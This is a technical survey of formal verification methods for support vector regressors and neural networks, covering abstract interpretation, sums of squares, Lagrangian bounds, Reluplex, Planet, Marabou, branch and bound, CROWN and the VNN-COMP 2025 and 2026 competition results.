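There is far less evidence on SVRs than on networks. Urban and Miné found in 2021 that the large majority of formal methods for machine learning verify trained neural networks. Ranzato and Zanella wrote in 2019 that they knew of no earlier work on formal robustness certification for support vector machines, and the tool they built handles only classifiers. The SMT results for SVRs come from one small group of researchers in 2016. Guidotti and colleagues ran several current solvers on the same queries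 for networks that model an electric motor, but there appears to be no such study for SVRs.

The closest measurements are for sigmoid networks, which also contain exponentials, one per neuron. With 32 sigmoids, MathSAT settled only one query. A Gaussian SVR with 32 support vectors has a formula of similar size, further complicated by squares in the exponents. If it is similarly hard, an SVR with several hundred support vectors is far beyond what a general-purpose solver can handle with a plain encoding. But this extrapolates from another kind of model, and one may be easier to solve than the other for reasons unrelated to size.

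*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) certifies the predictions of kernel regression and other models against an attacker who changes the labels of training examples. The certificates don't cover changes to the input. The paper uses kernel regression to classify images. On handwritten digits, taking account of how the individual models work substantially improved the certificates when training penalised large weights strongly, but not when the penalty was weak.

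### Abstract interpretation

Ranzato and Zanella's verifier, SAVer, uses abstract interpretation, which replaces each set of possible values with a simpler set that contains it. SAVer passes the whole input box through the kernel formula once to obtain bounds on the sum, without splitting cases or calling an SMT solver.

To keep track of repeated inputs, SAVer uses *reduced affine forms*. These write every intermediate quantity as a constant, plus a multiple of each input's deviation from the centre of its interval, plus one error term for everything non-linear. In the polynomial example, the inputs are x₁ = 5 + e₁ and x₂ = 1 + e₂, where e₁ and e₂ lie between −1 and 1. The calculation ends with

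D = 1.635 − 0.681e₁ + 0.001e₂ + 0.753r,

where r is the error term, also between −1 and 1. D therefore lies between 0.20 and 3.07. This proves that the class doesn't change, even though SAVer has not multiplied out the squares.

The same principle works for the two Gaussian kernels. Between x = 0.75 and x = 1, the curve 2exp(−x²) lies above each of its tangents, and 2exp(−(x − 0.5)²) lies below each of its tangents. Subtracting the tangents at the midpoint, x = 0.875, gives

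f(x) ≥ −0.808 − 0.324(x − 0.875),

which is at least −0.848 on the whole piece. Separate bounds gave −1.143 there, and the true minimum is −0.823. Most of the slopes cancel because both lines contain the same x. The remaining error comes from the curvature, so halving a small piece divides the error by about four, whereas it only halves the error of separate bounds.

Affine forms sometimes give looser bounds than intervals. For (1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)² with both inputs between −1 and 1, Ranzato and Zanella obtain −4 to 16 from intervals and −6 to 14 from affine forms. SAVer computes both and keeps the overlap, −4 to 14. It also rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so floating-point errors cannot make a bound too tight.

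The SAVer experiments used classifiers of handwritten digits and of clothing images, trained on between 1,000 and 60,000 images. The interval calculation took a few milliseconds per image, and the affine one took at most half a second. One pass of the affine calculation takes time proportional to N·n·log n for N support vectors and n inputs. This time grows linearly with the number of support vectors, whereas case splits can cause exponential growth.

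For comparison with neural networks, they used results published for DeepPoly, a network verifier that is also based on abstract interpretation. The numbers are the percentages of the first 100 digit images, excluding misclassified ones, for which each tool proved that the class stays the same when every pixel may change by up to δ:

| δ | SAVer, Gaussian kernel | SAVer, polynomial of degree 9 | DeepPoly, sigmoid network | DeepPoly, small network |
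|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 98.9 | 98 | 95 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 97.8 | 95 | 50 |
| 0.03 | 100 | 96.7 | 80 | 10 |

The sigmoid network was specially trained for robustness, and the small network was not. Ranzato and Zanella read DeepPoly's percentages off published charts, so those values are approximate. The comparison also changes both the model and the verifier. When DeepPoly fails to prove robustness, the network may be vulnerable, or DeepPoly's bounds may be too loose.

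SAVer proved robustness for fewer images when the classifier had more training data. Ranzato and Zanella attribute this to overfitting, but more training data also means more support vectors, which add error to the bounds. Part of the drop may therefore come from the verifier's looser bounds rather than from a less robust classifier.

SAVer's method also works for regression, because it bounds the kernel sum before taking the sign. Regression is easier in one respect, because an SVR has one output and needs no voting. For ten classes, the classifiers in these experiments combine 45 two-class decisions by voting, and SAVer bounds each decision separately. Ranzato and Zanella show that this can prevent a proof even if all 45 bounds are exact.

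Regression is harder in another respect, because it needs tighter bounds. A two-class proof needs only the sign of the sum, so an interval from 0.2 to 3.07 is enough. If the same sum were a prediction that had to stay within 0.5 of its central value, that interval would be too wide to prove it. The high percentages for classifiers are therefore weak evidence that SAVer's bounds would be tight enough for an SVR.

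### Sums of squares

For polynomial kernels, polynomial optimisation can give much tighter bounds. To prove that a polynomial is never below some number g, a program tries to write it as g plus terms that clearly cannot be negative inside the input box. These terms can be squares, or squares multiplied by expressions such as (x₁ − 4)(6 − x₁), which is non-negative whenever x₁ lies between 4 and 6. For the polynomial classifier, this works with a few terms, up to rounding:

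D(x) = 0.89 + 0.4(x₁ − 4)(6 − x₁) + 0.069(x₂ − 0.2x₁)² + 0.332(x₁ − 6.02)².

Every term after 0.89 is non-negative in the box, so D is at least 0.89. This is also its true minimum to two decimal places, whereas the affine forms gave a lower bound of 0.20. The method bounds the polynomial itself, so it applies to regressors unchanged. Once the program has found the terms, anyone can check the proof by multiplying them out.

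The program finds the terms by *semidefinite programming*, a form of convex optimisation in which the unknown is a matrix. For a kernel of degree 4, the matrix has one row for each monomial of degree at most 2. That is 55 rows for nine inputs and 308,505 for a 784-pixel image, so the method suits models with few inputs. With a fixed matrix size, the method is sound but incomplete, because a polynomial can be non-negative without being a sum of squares. Allowing squares of higher degree can tighten the bound but enlarges the matrix. A Gaussian kernel is not a polynomial, so an encoder would first have to replace each exponential with a polynomial and add a bound on the approximation error.

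### Lagrangian dual bounds

Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, link the kernels by a different method, which also handles exponentials. The two-kernel example shows the idea. Give each kernel its own copy of the input, u and v, and require u = v. Then drop that requirement and charge a price for breaking it, by adding 1.2(u − v) to the function:

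[2exp(−u²) + 1.2u] + [−2exp(−(v − 0.5)²) − 1.2v].

When u = v, the added terms cancel and the expression equals f, so its minimum over all u and v is at most the minimum of f. Each bracket contains only one variable and is easy to minimise. The first has a minimum of 1.936 at u = 1, and the second has a minimum of −2.790 at v ≈ 0.84. Their sum gives f(x) ≥ −0.854 for all x from 0 to 1, which proves the limit of −1.15 without any splitting. A multiplier of 0 gives the old bound of −1.264. Every multiplier gives a valid bound, so the program can adjust the multiplier step by step and stop as soon as the bound is good enough.

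Liu and colleagues' tool, SDVer, does this on a larger scale. It rewrites the support vector machine as a neural network with unusual activation functions. For a Gaussian kernel, one hidden layer squares the difference between each input and the corresponding component of each support vector. The next layer sums the squares and applies the exponential. With 1,000 support vectors and 784 pixels, the squaring layer has 784,000 neurons. SDVer assigns a Lagrange multiplier to each equation that links one layer to the next, which splits the problem into small parts that are easy to minimise.

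The experiments compared SDVer with SAVer on four two-class problems: the digits 0 and 1, the digits 4 and 9, ankle boots and bags, and shirts and coats. Each test used the first 100 images. With linear kernels, both tools proved the same percentage of images robust. With polynomial kernels, SDVer did equally well or slightly better, and with Gaussian kernels it proved more images robust in all four problems.

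SDVer has so far handled only two-class support vector machines, but its calculation bounds f itself, so it could also be applied to SVRs. An SVR with both an upper and a lower output limit would need two runs, one to bound the minimum of f and one to bound the minimum of −f. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no speed advantage. They ran it on a graphics processor and allowed up to 10.35 million optimization steps.

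## Experiments with procedures built for neural networks

A general-purpose solver treats a ReLU like any other "or" and the layers as a list of equations. Verifiers designed for neural networks exploit structure that such a solver does not use. Reluplex and Planet, both from 2017, kept the basic design of an SMT solver but changed how it handles ReLUs. Later tools do more work to compute bounds, and the fastest now do this on graphics processors (GPUs). Most published experiments compare whole tools, so working out which change produced which gain takes some care.

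### Reluplex

The simplex algorithm lets variables temporarily violate their bounds and repairs them one at a time. In Reluplex, Katz and colleagues extended this approach to ReLUs, so a neuron's input z and output h can temporarily violate h = max(0, z) until the solver repairs them as it would a violated bound.

Their example is a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, with z₁ = x, z₂ = −x and y = h₁ + h₂. The query asks for an x between 0 and 1 such that y is between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex proceeds as follows:

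1. All variables start at zero. Because y is too low, the solver raises it to 0.5, and it raises h₁ to 0.5 so that y = h₁ + h₂ still holds.
2. All the linear constraints now hold, but h₁ is 0.5 and max(0, z₁) is 0. The solver raises z₁ to 0.5.
3. This violates z₁ = x, so the solver raises x to 0.5.
4. This violates z₂ = −x, so the solver lowers z₂ to −0.5. The second ReLU should then output 0, and h₂ is already 0.

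Every constraint now holds, and the solver returns x = 0.5 without having split any cases.

Repairs can also undo one another in an endless cycle. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and splits on a ReLU when its count reaches five, a threshold that Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. The split creates one branch where z must be at least 0 and another where it must be at most 0. In the worst case the solver splits on every ReLU, which leaves only linear problems, so the search always ends.

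Reluplex also tightens the bounds on its variables during its search. Ordinary simplex solvers do this sparingly because it takes time, but it is worthwhile in Reluplex because tighter bounds settle some ReLUs without a split. When the bounds contradict each other, the solver works out which split caused the contradiction. If it has made eight nested splits and the fifth caused the contradiction, it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once.

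Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five existing solvers on two networks with 300 ReLUs each, from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They ran eight queries to check whether an output could reach a given value, with a limit of four hours.

| Solver | Queries settled | Times |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 | |
| Z3 | 0 | |
| Yices | 2 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSAT | 2 | 34 and 163 minutes |
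| Gurobi (linear and mixed-integer programming) | 3 | 1 second each |
| Reluplex | 8 | seven in 2 to 9 seconds, one in 93 seconds |

Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to exact arithmetic and to the lack of direct support for ReLUs. Reluplex used floating-point numbers, so some of its advantage comes from its arithmetic rather than from repairing ReLUs. But Gurobi also uses floating-point numbers, and it timed out on every query for which it had to split cases. A larger weakness of this comparison is that all eight queries had solutions, so it shows only how quickly each solver finds an input that satisfies a query, which can be much easier than proving that none exists.

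Reluplex also proved one property for 42 of these networks, with an average of 570 splits and five minutes per network, although 300 ReLUs allow about 10⁹⁰ combinations of states.

### Planet and the triangle relaxation

The main addition in Ehlers's tool, Planet, is a linear approximation of the whole network. If a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the approximation replaces h = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

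h ≥ 0

h ≥ z

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a graph of h against z, the constraints enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The ReLU's graph forms two sides of the triangle, and the third side connects its ends. The relaxed big-M encoding allows exactly the same values. Its two upper limits on h are u·a and z − l(1 − a). They allow the largest h when the fraction a is (z − l)/(u − l), where both limits equal the triangle's upper side.

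In the two-neuron network with y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), both neurons have l = −1 and u = 1, so each h is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two limits gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = x₁ + 0.5.

The x₂ terms cancel and y can be at most 1.5, whereas interval arithmetic gives 2. To prove y ≤ 1.2, the verifier still has to split, as the mixed-integer solver did with big-M:

| States fixed so far | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Proves 1.2? |
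|---|---|---|---|
| none | x₁ + 0.5 | 1.5 | no |
| h₁ off | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | yes |
| h₁ on | 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ | 1.5 | no |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | yes |
| h₁ on, h₂ on | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 | yes |

The proof needs three final cases instead of four, because with h₁ off the relaxation makes it unnecessary to split on h₂.

Planet uses a SAT solver to choose the ReLU states. Before each new choice, a linear programming solver checks whether the relaxation, combined with the states chosen so far, still allows a violation of the property. If not, Planet adds a clause that forbids this combination of states.

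Often only a few of the chosen states cause the conflict, and Planet looks for these with elastic filtering. It first allows every chosen state to be violated and minimises the total violation. It then enforces the state with the largest violation and repeats the calculation until no solution remains. The states enforced by then are enough to cause the conflict, so the clause needs to mention only them. If the solver had turned both neurons off in the example, a plain clause would rule out only that combination. Either state alone makes y > 1.2 impossible, so elastic filtering would produce a shorter clause, such as "h₁ is on", which rules out two combinations.

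Planet also derives constraints from linear programs that have a solution. It minimises the sum of the outputs of all ReLUs whose state is not yet fixed. If the minimum is above zero, they cannot all be off, so the solver adds the constraint that at least one must be on.

Ehlers tested Planet on 500 queries about a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Yices and Gurobi were too slow to be practical with the plain formula. When he added the linear approximation as extra constraints, Yices became fast enough to be useful but was still slower than Planet, and Gurobi became faster than Planet in most cases. This suggests that much of Planet's speed came from the linear approximation, which any solver can use, and less from its own search.

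Planet proved in under two minutes that a digit classifier would not label an image of a 3 as a 4 if most of the image's pixels changed by up to 8 per cent. With changes of up to 12 per cent, it timed out after four hours. The clauses it learned in this run were long, so each one eliminated few combinations.

### Marabou

Marabou began as a new implementation of Reluplex, but its default procedure is now DeepSoI instead of Reluplex's repair procedure (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). DeepSoI adds up how far the current values are from satisfying all the ReLUs and tries to reduce this sum to zero by partly random moves within the relaxation. For example, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, the two-neuron relaxation allows h₁ = h₂ = 0.75. Both true outputs are 0.5, so each value is off by 0.25 and the sum is 0.5. If the sum reaches zero, the solver has found a genuine counterexample. If it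 does not, the solver splits on the ReLU that affects the sum most. Wu and colleagues report that DeepSoI consistently outperforms the old procedure.

Wu and colleagues also reduced the computation each split needs. Previously, a split added an equation to the simplex solver, which then had to recompute its whole table. Marabou 2.0 instead introduces a variable a = h − z for each ReLU at the start and requires a ≥ 0. To turn the ReLU on, it then only has to set the upper bound of a to 0, which forces h = z. They report that this cut the simplex engine's running time by more than half. They also made the first round of bound propagation, which had sometimes been a bottleneck, about 60 times faster.

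Marabou 2.0 recomputes linear bounds for the network whenever the search reaches a new state. It can also split a query among several processors. By default, it splits on the input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs, and on the ReLUs otherwise. For sigmoid and tanh networks, a refinement loop adds linear constraints where a counterexample is spurious.

Wu and colleagues compared the new version with an early one on 745 queries, with one processor core and a one-hour limit. The new version was at least twice as fast on 428 queries and at least ten times as fast on 263. Its median peak memory was 57 megabytes, compared with 604 for the early version. The early version already had a simpler form of bound propagation, so these figures measure the combined effect of years of improvements and don't show how much DeepSoI alone contributed.

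### Branch and bound

Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) showed, in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, that Reluplex, Planet and mixed-integer programming are all forms of *branch and bound*, a standard method of optimisation. They first turn the property into a final layer with a single output that is negative only if the input violates the property. For the property y ≤ 1.2, this output is 1.2 − y. Verification then means deciding whether the minimum is below zero:

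1. Choose a subproblem. At the start, the only one is the whole input region.
2. Split it in two, either by fixing a ReLU's state or by cutting an input's range in half.
3. Compute a lower bound on the output for each part, using a relaxation. If the bound is above zero, discard the part.
4. Run the network on some inputs from each remaining part. If the output is negative, stop with a counterexample.
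5. Repeat until no parts remain, which proves the property.

In this scheme, Reluplex and Planet differ mainly in their relaxations. Both require h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, but Reluplex replaces the triangle's sloping upper side with the weaker h ≤ u. On the two-neuron network, this would leave the first bound at 2 instead of 1.5. Neither tool recomputes all its bounds with a new linear relaxation after each split.

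Bunel and colleagues built versions that do. They ran all the methods on one processor core with a two-hour limit. On 188 properties of the aircraft networks, the best existing tool, Reluplex, settled 79 per cent. Their best version, BaBSB, settled 98 per cent within one hour and reached 79 per cent in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took.

They changed one part at a time to see which parts mattered. BaBSB uses a quick estimate to choose the input range whose splitting should give the best bound. When they split the longest range instead, the search visited about ten times as many subproblems. Splitting on ReLUs instead of inputs made little further difference on these networks, which have only five inputs. Even the version that split on ReLUs in a fixed order, as Planet does, clearly outperformed Planet. They attribute this to recomputing the bounds after every split.

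This recomputation is expensive:

| Method | Splits on | Average time per subproblem |
|---|---|---|
| BaBSB | inputs, chosen by estimated benefit | 1.81 s |
| BaB | inputs, longest range first | 2.11 s |
| reluBaB | ReLUs, in order | 1.69 s |
| Reluplex | ReLUs repaired too often | 0.30 s |
| Gurobi with Planet's bounds | big-M variables | 0.017 s |
| Planet | ReLUs | 0.0015 s |

BaBSB therefore spends about 1,200 times as long on each subproblem as Planet, but it still finishes more proofs because it needs far fewer subproblems. The comparison is flawed, however, because Reluplex and Planet used GLPK, a free linear programming library, while the new versions used Gurobi, which may be faster. The difference in libraries probably widened the gap in time, but a faster library would not reduce the number of subproblems.

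Tighter bounds stopped being worthwhile on larger networks. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), a longer version of the study, added digit classifiers with 784 inputs and either 1,226 or 4,804 ReLUs. Solving one linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network and several seconds on the larger one. Reluplex, Planet and reluBaB, which computes the tightest bounds, failed to settle even the easy properties within 100 seconds. The most successful method, BaBSR, used loose bounds but chose carefully which ReLU to split on, scoring all open ReLUs in a single backward pass through the network and taking the one with the highest score. It clearly outperformed Gurobi's mixed-integer solver on the larger network. On the smaller one, Gurobi did slightly better on the hardest properties, perhaps because BaBSR's scores become less reliable after many splits.

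The best method also depends on the weights. On small networks whose neurons within each layer were strongly correlated, the mixed-integer solver did best and BaBSR was among the worst of the methods that split on ReLUs. BaBSR's score assumes that fixing one ReLU leaves the others unchanged, which is wrong when the neurons are correlated.

The study also isolated the effect of the margin, which the comparisons of general-purpose solvers had left open. Starting from a network with ten inputs and four layers of 25 neurons, the researchers varied one quantity at a time. Properties were easy to check when they held or failed by a wide margin and much harder when the margin was narrow. More inputs and wider layers also increased the solving time. Almost all the methods showed the same trends, so the difficulty seems to come from the problems themselves and not just from one solver. The experiment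 used only 27 networks, so the pattern may not hold generally.

### Linear bounds on graphics processors

Solving linear programs had become the bottleneck, and the 2019 study suggested using GPUs to compute bounds instead. GPUs are fast at multiplying matrices but poorly suited to linear programming. *Fast and Complete* (2020) therefore replaced the linear programs in branch and bound with *linear bound propagation*.

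The bound y ≤ x₁ + 0.5 is a small example of this method. It came from replacing each ReLU with its upper line and collecting the terms, without a linear programming solver. In a deeper network, the verifier starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the neurons of the last hidden layer with lines, which gives a bound in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the inputs are left. The maximum of the final bound over a box of inputs then follows from the signs of its coefficients. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes CROWN, a leading method of this kind, as a few orders of magnitude faster than linear programming.

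For any α between 0 and 1, h ≥ αz is a valid lower bound on a ReLU, but the choice of α affects how tight the bound on the network's output is. In the two-neuron network, α = 1 for both neurons gives y ≥ 2x₁ − 1, which can be as low as −1, while α = 0 gives y ≥ 0, the true minimum. The verifier improves α by gradient ascent and can stop at any time because every permitted α gives a valid bound.

CROWN alone cannot use the condition that a split places on the inputs. Suppose its upper bound in the branch with h₁ off were 2x₁ − x₂. This bound reaches 2 at (1, 0) over the whole box, but the branch contains only inputs with x₁ ≤ x₂, where the expression never exceeds 1. Within the branch, x₂ − x₁ is never negative, so adding β(x₂ − x₁) for any β ≥ 0 keeps the bound valid. With β = 1, the bound becomes x₁, which is at most 1 over the whole box. SDVer uses the same Lagrangian technique for support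 vector machines. Wang and colleagues give each split its own β and optimise these together with the α values.

The β values also keep the verifier complete. Some combinations of ReLU states cannot occur for any input, and a verifier that ignores the split conditions may never discard them. When the verifier includes these conditions, raising β can push the bound past any limit, which shows that the branch is empty.

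Linear programs normally rely on fixed bounds for the hidden neurons. Beta-CROWN can improve those bounds along with the final bound, so its final bound can be tighter than a typical linear program's. In tests on classifiers of small colour images, it was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programming. The speedup came from both a better algorithm and different hardware, since the linear programs could not run on a GPU.

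The resulting tool, alpha-beta-CROWN, processes subproblems in large batches. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes how it processes thousands of them together through a single series of matrix multiplications. For models with few inputs, the tool can also split the input box, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that a GPU can process tens of thousands of small boxes at once. The bound on each box can then be fairly coarse, because the relaxation becomes more accurate as the boxes shrink.

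### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains a ReLU's graph between l and u, so a method that relaxes each neuron separately can improve on it only by first tightening l and u. Salman and colleagues called this limit a convex relaxation barrier in 2019. In the two-neuron network, l = −1 and u = 1 are already exact, so any such method leaves the bound at 1.5, however long it runs.

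The loss comes from treating the neurons as independent. Each of z₁ and z₂ can take any value between −1 and 1, but not every combination is possible. Because x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the pair (z₁, z₂) lies in a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The absolute values of z₁ and z₂ therefore add up to at most 1, and so do the two outputs. A relaxation of both neurons together can include h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1, which proves the property without a split.

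A *cutting plane* is an inequality that holds for every real behaviour of the network but excludes part of the relaxation. The new inequality excludes the point h₁ = h₂ = 0.75, where the relaxation reached 1.5. Useful cuts are harder to find in a large network, because a group of k neurons can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of states and there are very many groups to choose from. Alpha-beta-CROWN includes two methods for adding cuts to its bound propagation, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS.

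Splitting also overcomes the barrier, because a ReLU with a fixed state needs no relaxation. To test this, Wang and colleagues stopped branch and bound early and used the bounds it had reached. In many settings, they proved robustness for more images than methods designed to break the barrier did. They also proved it for more images than a method based on semidefinite programming, which usually gives the tightest relaxations, and took about a thousandth of the time.

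*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) uses joint relaxations of several neurons inside branch and bound. The method splits only on ReLUs, because splitting on inputs is inefficient when a network has many inputs.

### Learned clauses and faster bounds

Plain branch and bound has no equivalent of an SMT solver's learned clauses, so it may reach the same conflict again in many branches.

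NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, brings clause learning back. As in solvers such as Z3, a SAT solver chooses the ReLU states and learns from conflicts. A theory solver then uses an abstraction of the network to check whether the chosen states still allow a violation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) includes the developers' statement that NeuralSAT needs no parameter tuning. NeuralSAT came second to alpha-beta-CROWN in that competition, so clause learning is at least compatible with high speed. Because the competition compared whole tools, measuring what the clauses contribute would require running NeuralSAT on the same queries with clause learning switched off.

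The evidence that better bounds matter is stronger. Gurobi became faster than Planet once it was given Planet's relaxation. The branch-and-bound methods of Bunel and colleagues outperformed Reluplex and Planet, even though they learned no clauses and the other two both analyse conflicts. Marabou 2.0 achieved its speedups before its developers had finished adding full clause learning. All three results came from CPUs, so GPUs cannot explain them. GPUs explain part of alpha-beta-CROWN's speed, but its advantage over linear programming also depends on an algorithm that suits a GPU.

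Learned clauses may matter less for neural networks because many neurons usually contribute to each bound. A clause that mentions 30 ReLUs rules out only about one in a billion combinations, and Planet's clauses were long on the kind of query where it needed help. A GPU also works on thousands of subproblems at once, so a clause learned from one of them comes too late for the rest of the batch. However, short clauses could save a lot of work on networks where a few neurons determine the outcome, and these experiments don't rule that out.

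The two ideas also overlap, because a learned clause can be written as a linear inequality. With the big-M variables a₁ and a₂, the clause "h₁ is on or h₂ is on" becomes a₁ + a₂ ≥ 1. A verifier that accepts cutting planes can add this inequality to tighten its bounds, even in branches where it has not yet fixed the state of h₁ or h₂.

In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN's developers added Clip-and-Verify, another way to discard cases. It removes parts of a subproblem that cannot contain a counterexample, then tightens the bounds on the hidden neurons in what remains. The two-neuron network shows why this can help. Ehlers's bound tightening confines any violation there to x₁ > 0.7, so a verifier can discard 70 per cent of the input box before its first split.

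The developers of Clip-and-Verify report that it reduced both the problem size and the total running time by more than half when they verified neural Lyapunov functions, which certify that a controlled system settles into a stable state. This figure covers only one kind of problem and comes from the developers' own description of the tool, published by Kaulen and colleagues.

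## What the verification competitions measure

Developers of new verifiers usually choose the networks, time limits and competing tools themselves, so results from different papers are hard to compare. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has run its entrants on common problems every year since 2020. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 edition, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the newest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

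### Rules and scoring

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which can total at most six hours, such as six instances of an hour each or 100 of 3.6 minutes each. Most proposers prefer many short instances. In 2026, however, the limits of two benchmarks totaled 11.5 and 15 hours.

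The organisers run every tool on rented Amazon servers. Each team picks one of three machines of equal cost. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two have fewer processors and a GPU. The top eight tools of 2026 all ran on the machine with 32 processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory.

A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for a timeout. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if the guess is right more than about 94 per cent of the time. Finishing before the time limit earns no extra points. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100 and no tool gets less than zero, so a benchmark with 12 instances counts as much as one with 1,080.

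Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance. If one tool claims a proof and another returns a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to see whether it breaks the property. If no tool finds a counterexample, they accept a claimed proof without checking it. Since 2026, a counterexample whose output misses the required condition by up to 0.0001 still earns points, but it can't overturn another tool's claimed proof.

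### What the property format takes from SMT-LIB

The networks come in ONNX, a common file format for trained models, and the properties in VNN-LIB. Ladner and colleagues describe the first version of VNN-LIB as a subset of SMT-LIB. The property that the two-neuron network's output stays below 1.2 looks like this:

```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
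(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (>= Y_0 1.2))
```

The declarations and the order of operators come from SMT-LIB. The file also describes a counterexample, as an SMT query does, but it doesn't contain the network. Z3 could read these lines, but it would return "sat" because nothing in them connects the output to the inputs. Using a general-purpose solver requires first translating the ONNX file into equations.

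The first version could not express linear relations between variables or properties of several networks, so benchmark proposers moved parts of their properties into the networks. One benchmark requires an aircraft controller's output to stay close to a linear function of its inputs, so its proposers added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. A power grid benchmark has extra layers that compute the sines and cosines its property needs.

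Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. It allows non-linear operations and several networks. Four of the 2026 benchmarks came only in the new version. One of them checks monotonicity, which requires comparing a network's outputs at two inputs.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition and thirteen entered in 2026. The table lists the top four tools in each year's regular track, which had 16 benchmarks in 2025 and 24 in 2026. Each benchmark was worth up to 100 points, so the highest possible scores were 1,600 and 2,400.

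| Year | Tool | Score | Proved | Refuted | Wrong or without a valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| 2025 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| 2025 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| 2025 | CORA | 987.2 | 926 | 946 | 2 |
| 2026 | alpha-beta-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
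| 2026 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 2026 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The regular track of 2026 had 3,373 instances. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 59 per cent of them, refuted 35 per cent and left 6 per cent (209 instances) unsolved. Nearly a third of all instances came from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers, safeNLP, and Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all of these. Without safeNLP, the unsolved share rises to 9 per cent. Six benchmarks of image classifiers account for 199 of the 209 unsolved instances.

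Vibecheck is a newcomer that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who is one of the competition's organisers, created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Much like established verifiers, it combines bound propagation, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a GPU. It came close to first place, which suggests that known methods, well implemented, account for most of what the best tools can do.

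The penalty for wrong answers can change the ranking. NeuralSAT settled 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP instances in 2026 but lost every point on that benchmark because of 86 wrong or unsupported answers. Eight more such answers erased its score on another benchmark. If these answers had earned zero points without a penalty, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 and finished third instead of fourth.

The competition results also show progress on ACAS Xu, a benchmark built from the collision-avoidance networks in the Reluplex experiments. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances within the 116-second limit, and alpha-beta-CROWN usually needed less than three seconds.

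### Why a large network can be easier than a small one

The next table shows ten benchmarks from 2026 with alpha-beta-CROWN's results. Where limits may vary within a benchmark, the time is an average.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Non-linear parts | Input region | Time limit | Proved / refuted / unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU, drone control | 275 | ReLU | ring-shaped regions of states, 6 inputs | under 30 s | 68 / 12 / 0 |
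| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | ReLU | box around variants of a sentence, 30 inputs | 20 s | 418 / 662 / 0 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft | 13,000 | ReLU | ranges of flight states, 5 inputs | 116 s | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| ViT, images | 68,000–76,000 | softmax and others | each of 3,072 values ± 1/255 | 100 s | 123 / 0 / 77 |
| ml4acopf, power grid | 4,000–680,000 | ReLU, sigmoid, sine, cosine | changes to a load profile, 22–402 inputs | 600 s | 62 / 6 / 1 |
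| CORA, images | 575,000–1.1 million | ReLU | set around an image, 784 or 3,072 inputs | 30 s | 25 / 127 / 28 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | sign function, max pooling | each pixel value ± 1 to 15 | 480 s | 0 / 36 / 9 |
| CIFAR-100, images | 2.5–3.8 million | ReLU | set around an image, 3,072 inputs | 100 s | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| TLL, synthetic | 17,000–67 million | ReLU | full square from −2 to 2, 2 inputs | 600 s | 20 / 12 / 0 |
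| VGG-16, images | 138 million | ReLU, max pooling | one pixel up to all 150,528 values | 1,200 s | 18 / 0 / 0 |

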